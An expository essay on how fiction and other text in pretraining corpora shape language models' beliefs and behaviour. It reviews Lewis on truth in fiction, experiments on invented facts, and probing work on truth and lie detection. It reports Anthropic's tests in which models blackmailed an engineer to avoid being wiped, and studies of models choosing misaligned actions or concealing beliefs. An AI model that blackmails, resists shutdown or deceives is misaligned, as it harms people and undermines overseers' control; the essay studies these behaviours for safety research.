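Unlike propagandists, who want readers to believe their false sentences, novelists expect readers to know that the events they describe never happened.

Novels also contain true statements about the world. Arthur Conan Doyle invented Sherlock Holmes, but Baker Street, where Holmes lives, is a real street in London, Victorian Londoners did travel in horse-drawn cabs, and a man with a bullet in his leg does limp. A model that learned about Victorian transport from Doyle's stories would learn mostly true things.

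### What is true in a story

In an influential account, *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) treats "Holmes lives in Baker Street" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street". The short sentence is false as a report about London, while the long one is true. To decide what else is true in a story, Lewis considers possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Of the worlds where somebody tells the same story as known fact, he picks those that differ least from ours, and whatever holds in them is true in the story. Doyle doesn't need to write that Holmes has a heart, because people in our world have one.

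Philosophers call a closely related idea the Reality Principle. *Fictional truth*, a chapter that defends it, gives Kendall Walton's 1990 formulation, in which a further statement is true in a story if it would have been true had the story's basic facts been real. Many philosophers doubt that the principle covers every story, because critics have produced enough counterexamples. But it roughly describes how people read, and so explains why novels contain so much accurate information. Readers assume that a story's world is like ours unless the author indicates otherwise, so an author who wants water to flow uphill has to mention it.

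Lewis's second version compares the story's world with the world as the author's community believed it to be. If a novelist of 1840 describes a cholera outbreak without mentioning its cause, the first version implies that contaminated water caused it, as it does in our world. The second implies that bad air caused it, as most readers of the time would have assumed. The second version is the better guide to what a training corpus contains, because novelists fill in the background from their own beliefs, so their fiction repeats the shared errors of its period along with the shared knowledge.

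In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) discussed how stories can teach readers about the real world. An author and her readers may share an understanding that she invents particular people and events but keeps to the truth on general questions. Readers can then learn from her if she is well informed. A story can also put into words something that readers already had plenty of evidence for but had never stated.

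Lewis points out that both routes can also spread error. The author may be mistaken, or may exploit the understanding to deceive people. If readers already have misleading evidence, reading a falsehood in a story may be enough to make them believe it. And a story that contradicts itself may persuade them that something impossible could happen.

Readers also carry information from one story to another. In Lewis's example, a dragon called Scrulch breathes fire, whether that comes from his own tale or from other tales about dragons. No report about the world could correct this convention, because there are no dragons. Stories about intelligent machines have conventions too, such as the machine that resists when its makers try to switch it off.

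### How much of a corpus is fiction

Good figures for the share of fiction in current web corpora are hard to find. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, describe even the broader category of narrative as "largely unexplored". They scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, on features such as conflict, sensory detail and a character's point of view. They deliberately oversampled narrative, so their sample cannot give an overall share. Much narrative is also true, or at least sincere, like a blogger's account of a job interview.

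Other classifications don't isolate fiction either. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts 200 billion tokens of web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. One format is creative writing, which need not be fiction. *Register Always Matters* (2025) counts 545 billion tokens of "narrative" in a large English web corpus, but uses that label for news and blogs. It puts song lyrics and poems in a separate class of 20 billion tokens.

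*Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) comes closest to a direct estimate, though the estimate is old. It puts fiction at 1.7% of ukWac, an earlier crawl of British websites. At the same share, Dolma would contain about 50 billion tokens of fiction, or roughly half a million novels of 100,000 tokens each. This is only an illustration, because the share depends on which pages a developer keeps. Wettig and colleagues found that filters designed to select high-quality pages also change the mix of topics and formats, so a developer could halve the amount of fiction without intending to.

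Collections of books can contain far more fiction. *Fiction Sentence Expansion and Enhancement via Focused Objective and Novelty Curve Sampling* (2019) describes BookCorpus, which was used to train some early language models, as free fiction, mostly romance, written by users of one website.

### How fiction gets mixed up with fact

In principle, a model can learn from fiction without treating it as fact. A perfect predictor would give the name Sherlock Holmes a much higher probability in text that resembles Doyle's stories than in a Victorian census. In practice, the training text often lacks the title pages and other signs of genre that such a predictor would use.

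One reason is that models train on long books in pieces. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their models on at most 2,048 tokens at a time during the main stage of pretraining, and 16,384 in a later stage. A novel of 100,000 tokens would fill 49 of the shorter pieces or seven of the longer ones, and only the first piece would include the title page. The style of the other pieces still gives clues that they are fiction, but these can be ambiguous. Johnson and colleagues found that creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections tend to present events from somebody's point of view. A page from a first-person novel may therefore look much like a sincere blog post.

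People who write about fiction also often leave out the words "in the story", as Lewis notes. A fan who writes that Holmes's enemy Moriarty died at the Reichenbach Falls in 1891 expects readers to supply them. Plot summaries and reviews therefore state fictional events in the plain style of a reference work, the style models tend to favour when documents disagree.

A user's prompt can also resemble a story when the user does not mean it as one. Suppose that fiction makes up 1.7% of a corpus, and that a certain kind of dramatic opening, with a secret, a deadline and a threatened character, occurs in 60% of fiction but only 1% of other text. The probability that a text with such an opening is fiction is then

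$$\frac{0.017 \times 0.60}{0.017 \times 0.60 + 0.983 \times 0.01} \approx 0.51$$

A model that matched this corpus would treat the opening as fiction about half the time, even though fiction is rare overall. This matters for safety tests because they often use dramatic scenarios.

On some subjects, nearly all the accounts are invented. Few people have described a real meeting with an alien or a real conversation with a ghost, but thousands have written stories about them. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 accounts of an artificial intelligence discovering that its owners plan to switch it off, and 950 of them are fiction. A model asked about this subject then draws on text that is 95% fiction, even if fiction is a small share of the whole corpus. Even clear labels may not keep a model from treating these stories as fact, since Slocum and colleagues found that models adopted planted claims despite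 warnings that the claims were false.

### An experiment with invented events

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tested what models learn from text about things that never happened. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to invent 100 events with made-up people and places, avoiding science fiction and fantasy. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a structured list of facts, then used it to write news articles, social media feeds, encyclopaedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, along with questions about them. To exclude questions answerable from general knowledge, the researchers kept only those that GPT-4o got wrong without seeing the document.

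Several open models from Meta and Google were then trained further on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models never saw the questions during this training, but their accuracy on a multiple-choice version still rose, and larger models improved more. A model trained only on ordinary web text did not improve, so the invented documents must have caused the change. The invented documents did not seem to damage what the models knew about the real world. The models became slightly worse at predicting answers to real trivia questions, but the decline was about the same after training on web text alone.

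The structured lists of facts helped least, although they looked like the clearest source. Models trained on the lists memorised most of them almost perfectly but improved less on the questions than models trained on varied documents. An invented fact may therefore spread more easily through articles and blog posts than through a bare list, as Slocum and colleagues' results with planted claims also suggest.

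Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained some models on documents about two thirds of the events and then tested them on the remaining third. Accuracy on those questions rose almost as much as on questions about the events in the training text. Since the documents did not contain the answers, the models had probably picked up patterns in the way GPT-4o invents things, such as the kinds of name it often produces, and used them to guess. The researchers conclude that they cannot cleanly separate learning the facts from learning the style.

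The documents also had nothing to mark them as fiction, like an extract that has lost its title page, and no other text contradicted them. The experiment shows that models can absorb fiction under those conditions, but not that a model would take a labelled novel as fact.

### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

Fiction may also affect what a model does. The best-known case is a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its researchers placed models from several companies in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI system had the goal of serving American interests and could read a company's email. The emails revealed that a man named Kyle was about to wipe the system and was having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

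Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour:

- The training that was supposed to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged it.
- Training for other abilities had generalised badly.
- Safety training had gaps, and in situations outside its coverage the model went back to what it had learned in pretraining.

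Kutasov and colleagues now think the third explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail test asked the model to act on its own with tools such as email. They suggest that the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way its pretraining text made likely for an AI character.

In one check, researchers changed the AI's name in a related scenario, where the model has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. Safety training therefore seems to work less well when the model plays a character other than Claude.

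In another experiment, researchers tried to change the model's expectations directly. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AI systems that behave well, then on ordinary chats. The stories were clearly fictional and did not focus on blackmail or the other situations in the tests. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chats.

Larger and more varied sets of documents did better. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how the model should think and behave. Training on machine-written documents about this constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories just showed a character handling a difficult conversation well, with narration that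 explained the character's thoughts. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features mattered, and say any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

### How strong is the case against science fiction?

These experiments measured how further training changed a model's behaviour, but not where the original behaviour came from. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but they do not report testing this by removing science fiction from a corpus.

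A news headline made Anthropic's claim about the cause of Claude's blackmail attempts stronger. In a post quoted by Leistner (2026), Anthropic says it believes the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description also covers news articles, forum arguments and research papers about dangerous AI. The headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, mentions only stories and leaves out the word "believe".

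The evidence for gaps in safety training is better, but it also has a weakness. To test whether later training had caused the problem, Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Misbehaviour fell in all of them, including one without any special documents. This counts against the idea that safety training encouraged blackmail. However, the researchers chose training tasks aimed at making the model harmless, which they expected to help, so the result provides less evidence about whether training for other abilities, such as coding, had contributed.

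Training without any stories also reduced misbehaviour, and some of it worked extremely well.

| Further training | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | Average of three tests | 22% | About 3% |
| Chats in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice | Average of three tests | 22% | About 1% |
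| Documents about the constitution, with positive stories | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

The last row comes from a different test and a different starting model, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. Still, if bad stories had caused the behaviour, it would be a little surprising that 3 million tokens of advice to users nearly eliminated it. The stories could be the cause if the advice filled the gap in safety training and the model no longer fell back on them. But that explanation works equally well if the model had been falling back on crime novels, office politics or its own reasoning about its goals.

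A model could also choose blackmail by working out how to achieve the goal it was given, with no help from stories about machines. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues published, a model that chose blackmail argued that its main goal was to serve American interests, that it could not do so if Kyle wiped it, and that the affair gave it leverage. But a model's written reasoning may not reveal the real cause of its choice, so the example doesn't settle whether such stories played a part.

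### Models trained on different text about AI

To test whether pretraining text causes this kind of behaviour, researchers need to change the text and train again from the beginning. Tice and colleagues did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary web text. For another, they removed about 9% of the pretraining data by filtering out documents that discussed AI or described intelligent non-human characters in negative terms, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two used the ordinary text with about 1% machine-written documents added. One model's added documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

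Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Claude wrote the scenarios based on articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. The added documents covered the scenarios based on articles, but the researchers wrote none for those based on textbooks.

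| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions from articles | Misaligned choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

This is much more direct evidence than Anthropic's that text about AI can affect a model's choices. Removing that text lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. The good examples had an even larger effect, which extended to questions they did not cover and persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

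The results for bad examples are much weaker. Random guessing would produce 50% on questions with two options. The model trained on ordinary text was already close to that, and adding bad examples brought it to about 50%. The bad examples had no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained with bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. However, they found lasting increases in misalignment when they added the bad examples later in pretraining.

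The researchers also trained each model only once, because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. The models are small, and choosing between two written options is very different from sending a blackmail email. Anthropic used larger models and more realistic tests but left the original corpus unchanged, so the two studies partly make up for each other's weaknesses.

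### Stories compared with other documents

Neither study isolates the effect of fiction. Tice and colleagues' filter removed science fiction, but also news reports, technical papers and general discussion of AI. Their machine-written documents also mixed research papers and news articles with passages of science fiction and plot summaries. Their study supports the claim that text about AI affects a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from stories.

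Tice and colleagues tested positive stories separately. They rewrote public-domain novels to include a good AI, such as a cheerful and loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. Adding these books, about 880 million tokens in total, to the late stage of pretraining improved behaviour far less than adding the documents about specific dilemmas did. A second collection, of nearly 29,000 shorter stories about a virtuous entity represented by a special symbol, also did much worse than those documents, though it helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was that entity.

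They offer several possible reasons. The more successful documents closely resembled the test questions. Most of a novel is plot, scenery and other characters, so it contains little information about the AI for its length. A 6.9-billion-parameter model may also be unable to apply a lesson from a riverboat adventure to a decision about its own replacement.

This is probably the best evidence against blaming science fiction in particular. If hundreds of millions of tokens of stories with good AI characters had so little effect, we should hesitate to assume that ordinary novels with bad ones had a large effect. The evidence is not decisive, since Anthropic's stories were effective with only 14 million tokens. Those stories showed an AI following the constitution, and the later ones also narrated a character's reasons. In many of the stories that Tice and colleagues used, the AI was not the main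 character. Science fiction about rebellious machines usually focuses on the machine and its motives, so in that respect it is closer to Anthropic's stories than to the altered *Huckleberry Finn*.

### Stated facts and expected behaviour

Fiction can make a model output false claims, such as that an invented battle took place. It can also change the model's predictions about what a character will do. These predictions become important when developers have the model play a character, as they do whenever they turn a base model into an assistant, because the model then does what it predicts an AI would do.

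A model can learn how a character should behave without behaving that way itself. After training on the constitution, Anthropic's models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Still, Anthropic's experimental models that recalled more of the constitution tended to blackmail less.

Stated facts and predictions about AI behavior also need different tests. A researcher can check a stated fact against records from outside the corpus. No such record exists of what an AI assistant will do when somebody threatens to wipe it, because the answer depends partly on how developers train it. When novelists first wrote that thinking machines resist being switched off, no such machines existed. If a model learns this expectation and acts on it, the sentence becomes true of that model. The match with reality would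 then come from the text's effect on the model rather than from anything the novelist observed. Tice and colleagues call the harmful case "self-fulfilling misalignment".

Anthropic's stories about admirable AI systems were written as a remedy for stories about murderous computers, but they are just as fictional. They were not meant to make Claude's understanding of existing machines more accurate, and adding more of them to a corpus would not add true reports. Whether they are good training data depends on how the model behaves after training on them, which a test of factual accuracy would not measure.

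## How a model tells reliable text from unreliable text

A model predicts text better if it can work out what kind of writer produced it. In the example of 100 documents, the clues were footnotes and other features of style, but a writer's earlier statements also help. Someone who has just written that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

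### False statements near other false statements

Under what Ravfogel and colleagues call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They looked for this pattern in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of news articles in which annotators had recorded whether each mentioned event happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions, from 2,913 articles, that the annotators were certain about, and about 2.1% of these events were false. If false events were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high, so finding one false event in an article raises the chance that another is false from 2.1% to about 4.3%.

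This is fairly weak support for the hypothesis. Such labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so a truthful report that a strike was called off and that talks never took place would contain two "false" events. The figures may show that denials cluster, rather than mistakes. The hypothesis is still plausible, because a writer's sources and habits affect the whole text.

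Ravfogel and colleagues built this pattern into their artificial world, where the two statements in a passage are either both correct or both random. Each statement gives a subject and an attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". Again, $\rho$ is the share of correct passages.

A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first statement has to hedge on the second. It gives the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spreads the remainder over all the others. A model that uses the first statement to identify the type of passage can be certain of the second attribute in truthful passages, and spread its probability evenly in random ones. When there are very many possible attributes, this lowers its loss by $-\log_2 \rho$ bits in a truthful passage and by $-\log_2(1-\rho)$ bits in a random one. The average saving is

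$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

If 80% of passages are truthful, the model saves 0.32 bits on each truthful passage and 2.32 bits on each random one, an average of 0.72 bits. If 99% are truthful, the average saving is only 0.08 bits. In both cases, most of the saving comes from the random passages, where a model that predicted the truth would be confidently wrong.

### Two phases of training

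Even the small saving changed what a network learned. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on 512 subjects, with 99% of the passages truthful. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches and then predicted the correct second attribute with almost complete certainty in every passage, including the random ones. Its activations began to separate truthful passages from random ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million passages. The change was abrupt, and at about the same time the network became less confident about the second attribute when the first statement was false.

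The separation was linear, which means that a flat boundary in the space of activations had truthful passages on one side and random ones on the other. In a simplified version of the network, the researchers could work out how this happens:

1. When the network reads "capital of France", it retrieves the attribute it has memorised, Paris.
2. It combines this with the attribute that actually follows. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a short vector of activations. If they differ, the vector is longer.
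3. A standard step called normalisation rescales every vector to the same length, which enlarges whatever remains in the short ones.
4. The network's prediction for the second attribute is therefore sharper after a correct first statement and flatter after a wrong one.

The network learned this only when some of the passages were false. The larger the share of truthful passages, the later the second phase came. It still came when 99.9% of the passages were truthful, but not when all of them were. The simplified version learned the separation even when every passage was truthful.

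The behaviour of real models fits the hypothesis. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, complete sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences of the same kind, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely than after two true ones. A classifier could also separate true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy, using activations from the model's middle and later layers. When the researchers shifted the activations towards the true side, the correct answer tended to become more likely, even after false sentences. This effect makes the hypothesis more convincing than the drop alone would, since a model that merely copied the pattern of its prompt would also do worse after false examples.

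However, the network in the artificial world learned only to detect when a statement differed from the answers it had memorised, because "true" there means frequent in the data. If most passages had named Lyon as the capital of France, "Lyon" would have been on the true side of the boundary.

### Groups of writers who are usually right

Checking statements against memory doesn't help on subjects where the model has no settled answer. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest how a model might judge text on such subjects. They treat the corpus as the work of many agents, such as the BBC or a conspiracy website. No agent is right about everything, but the accurate ones may share beliefs and ways of writing. A model could then learn to represent them as a group, which they call a truthful persona. If a text seemed to come from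 that group, the model would continue it as a member would, even on a subject the text's author had never covered.

The first test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, and Alpaca, an early assistant model. A probe used the model's activations after it had read a question, but before it had written anything, to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe reached an F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of about 65%. This was better than guessing but far from reliable. Since the activations could not yet contain the answer, the probe was probably responding to the question's style or to a false assumption in it.

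Joshi and colleagues then finetuned Alpaca on either true or false answers to some of the questions and tested it on questions about unrelated topics. If the model were only learning individual facts, training it on a question about blood types should not affect its answer about the climate.

| Finetuning | Truthful on TruthfulQA, graded by a model | Truthful on TruthfulQA, graded by people | Truthful on a second set of misconceptions, graded by people |
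|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The large changes on TruthfulQA support the idea that finetuning moved the model between ways of answering that it had already learned. Finetuning on a fifth of the questions worked about as well as using the full training set. However, "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, so the model may have partly learned to contradict the questioner. On the second set, the improvement from true answers was about five points, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, while the harm from false answers was much clearer.

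In a third experiment, the researchers controlled the whole corpus. They trained small networks on equations written by invented agents. Each operator in the equations had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to call true. In one corpus, some agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, while others used it at most 20% of the time. In another corpus, every agent was right about some operators and wrong about others, so no group was generally truthful.

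The networks then had to predict how new agents would use an operator that those agents had not used in training. When the corpus included a truthful group, the networks predicted that an agent who had been right about three operators would be right about the fourth. Without such a group, the predictions followed no clear pattern. The network gave false answers even for the most truthful new agent, because the most similar agent in its training data had been wrong about the fourth operator.

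This shows that a network can group its sources and use a source's group to fill in missing beliefs, but not that it can identify which group is right. The researchers chose the true meanings at random, so they could have swapped the words "true" and "false" in their description without changing any equations. Joshi and colleagues caution that the features behind a truthful persona may be spurious.

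In a real corpus, accurate writers tend to agree with each other more than mistaken ones do, which helps a model tell them apart. This helps less when a false belief has its own community. Members of a conspiracy movement, for example, cite the same sources and share a vocabulary, so a model can learn their persona as easily as that of the fact-checkers who oppose them.

A model can also infer a whole outlook from narrow evidence. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on outdated bird names made it more likely to give nineteenth-century answers. An old bird name is good evidence of when the writer lived, even though it contains little information about anything but birds, and a writer from that time would have held many other beliefs of the period. Unlike a model trained only on text from that period, a modern model has also learned newer answers, so finetuning it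 on a few harmless-looking facts can change which set it draws on.

### Learning more from trusted sources

A source's record could also affect how much a model later learns from it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this using random aliases for 4,000 famous people. In the first stage, the researchers finetuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on questions and answers about the aliases and on definitions linking each alias to a person. For example, the training data might define "xyz" as Cleopatra and include a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen".

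Every definition began with one of two tags, both meaningless strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers, and those with the second never did. Each tag introduced about a thousand aliases, so the model had many chances to learn which tag to rely on.

The second stage trained the model only on new definitions, all of them correct, with no questions or answers. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Even so, it later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

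The model does not seem to look up a definition's source when it answers a question. In the standard version of the experiment, a probe could not identify from the model's activations which tag had introduced an alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage of training leaves the parameters in a state where learning a definition improves answers to related questions more if the definition has the reliable tag than if it has the unreliable one. They found some evidence for this in the parameter updates but consider the explanation incomplete.

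However, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen in the first stage. On that test, it had apparently learned to discount the unreliable source but not to favour the reliable one. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model did best on definitions with the reliable tag.

A model can also absorb a source's errors more readily when the source has a good record. The researchers varied how often the tags were accurate. When the tags were right for 95% of aliases, the model absorbed false definitions with the trusted tag more than correct definitions with the distrusted one. In this experiment, "reliable" meant that a definition agreed with other training text, so a model could also treat a conspiracy website as reliable if enough pages in the corpus agreed with it.

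These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that the apparent credibility of the sources in their planted documents made almost no difference. One possible reason is that the training data contained many examples of the tags, and they almost always predicted whether a text agreed with other text. A famous university's name in a machine-written article is a much less reliable sign of this.

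Even if a model learned only half as much from each document because of its source, it could still learn a planted claim from 40,000 of them. Learning less from certain sources is therefore more likely to help against a handful of conflicting pages than against a large campaign.

### Searching for truth without labels

A model that separates reliable from unreliable text might contain a truth direction, which researchers could read even when the model's answers are wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find one without human labels marking statements as true or false. They avoided these because, they argued, models that imitate people copy their errors, and models trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect.

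Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses a simple fact about truth: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each yes-or-no question, the researchers made one text that answered "yes", written $x^+$, and another that answered "no", written $x^-$. They recorded the model's activations for each and removed the average difference between "yes" texts and "no" texts, so that the method would not simply detect the last word. They then trained a probe $p$, which turns activations into a probability of being true, to minimise

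$$L = \bigl[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from giving every statement a probability of one half, because it is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero.

Across ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for a calibrated version of the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with the correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in the prompt of one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy did not fall.

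But the loss function does not identify which of the probe's two groups of answers is the true one, because reversing every probability leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate when they scored the probe, and described how statements joined by "and" might identify the true group without labels.

### Finding Alice's opinion instead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can satisfy the method's test of truth perfectly by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it does not, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero.

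This proves only that such probes can exist. In practice, training might still find truth if it were the most prominent property in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added competing properties to film reviews and tested whether several methods that use no labels could tell if each review was positive. When they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes had learned to detect which of the two words was present.

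In a more realistic version, the researchers randomly chose whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and included her opinion in the prompt. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. In a subtler test, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude towards companies. On texts about companies, almost half the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted her view.

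These prompts deliberately made Alice's opinion prominent. One said that she was an expert, that everybody agreed with her and that people always copied her answers. Even so, the experiment shows a real weakness in the method. Alice's opinions are as consistent as the truth, since she never thinks a review is both positive and negative. This is a form of the alternative systems objection to coherentism. The activations still contained the information about the reviews, but it was less prominent than Alice's view, and nothing in the method favored it.

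### Truth, likely text and common belief

Labelled examples can rule out some properties that a probe might detect instead of truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on Meta's Llama 2 models using simple statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They wanted to know whether the probes detected truth or just likely text.

Negated sentences help to separate true text from likely text. Llama's most likely ending for "The city of Paris is not in" was "France", which makes the sentence false. Across one set of negated sentences about Spanish words, a statement's probability and its truth had a correlation of −0.89. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to detect likely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some sets of this kind.

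Truth probes generalised much better in the larger models. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", identified correct translations of Spanish words more than 95% of the time. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about "larger than" was opposite to the one for "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions agreed.

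The directions also affected what the models wrote. Marks and Tegmark shifted a false statement's activations by the average difference between those for true and false statements, then asked the model to label the statement. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model called the false statement true as confidently as it did true statements. A direction taken from sentences about cities and their negations gave a score of 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. But a direction taken from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts gave 0.70, which the researchers could not explain.

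In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) raised two problems for this line of research, which Marks and Tegmark discuss. The first is that an earlier probe, by Azaria and Mitchell, failed on sentences containing the word "not", so it had probably learned something that only accompanied truth in its training examples. The second, which is harder to solve with better examples of the same kind, is that a probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect whether a statement is commonly believed, or whether someone could verify it. Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish these possibilities, because nearly everyone is right about facts such as the location of Paris.

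To decide what a probe detects, researchers need statements on which its possible targets disagree.

| Statement | Is it true of the world? | Do people commonly believe it? | Is it likely as text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | No | No | Yes |
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | No | Many do | Yes |
| Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street | No | Only as part of a story | Yes |
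| Contaminated water spreads cholera, in text from 1840 | Yes | No | No |

The first two rows separate truth from likely text, and Marks and Tegmark tested sentences like these. A probe for common belief would also get both rows right. The knuckle claim would reveal that such a probe tracks belief rather than truth, provided that its training examples contained no similar myths. A probe that labels the Holmes sentence true could be correctly tracking what is true in Doyle's stories, so researchers would have to compare the sentence alone with versions that mention the stories or the real London.

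Slocum and colleagues provide a more recent test of the difference between truth and support in the training text. They finetuned a model on false claims, and their general-knowledge probe classified most of the claims outside the egregious class as true. This is what we would expect if the probe tracked agreement with the training text, since the rest of the corpus contradicted the egregious claims most.

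Work on lie detection addresses the related but different question of whether a model's answer matches its own belief. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) evaluated four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors generally worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested 13 models trained to conceal a belief, after confirming the belief in their written reasoning. The three detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models.

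The fourth detector read the model's written reasoning and reached 82% balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers. That score is partly an artefact, because the method used to confirm the model's beliefs favoured beliefs that appeared in its reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Even a perfect detector would not catch a sincere mistake. If a model had learned from its corpus that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, and said so, the detector should classify the statement as honest.

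### What is so and what a person would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why having people label which answers are true may not solve this problem. A model that learns to give the answers its labellers like might report what is true, or it might report what a human would believe. Both policies can produce the same answers during training.

Suppose developers train a model to judge from photographs and other records whether bridges are sound. People label 1,000 cases. They get 950 right, but in the other 50 they call a bridge sound because fresh paint hides a crack. A model that reports each bridge's actual condition agrees with 950 of the labels, while one that predicts what the labellers concluded agrees with all 1,000. Training on these labels therefore favours the second model, even if both have the information to detect the cracks.

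The developers might remove the difficult cases and train only on the 950 where they are sure of their labels. Both policies then get a perfect score, so the training data no longer favour the wrong policy, but they do not favour the right one either. Which policy the network learns depends on how it generalises to the cases the developers left out. Adding more easy cases does not help, because the two policies agree on all of them.

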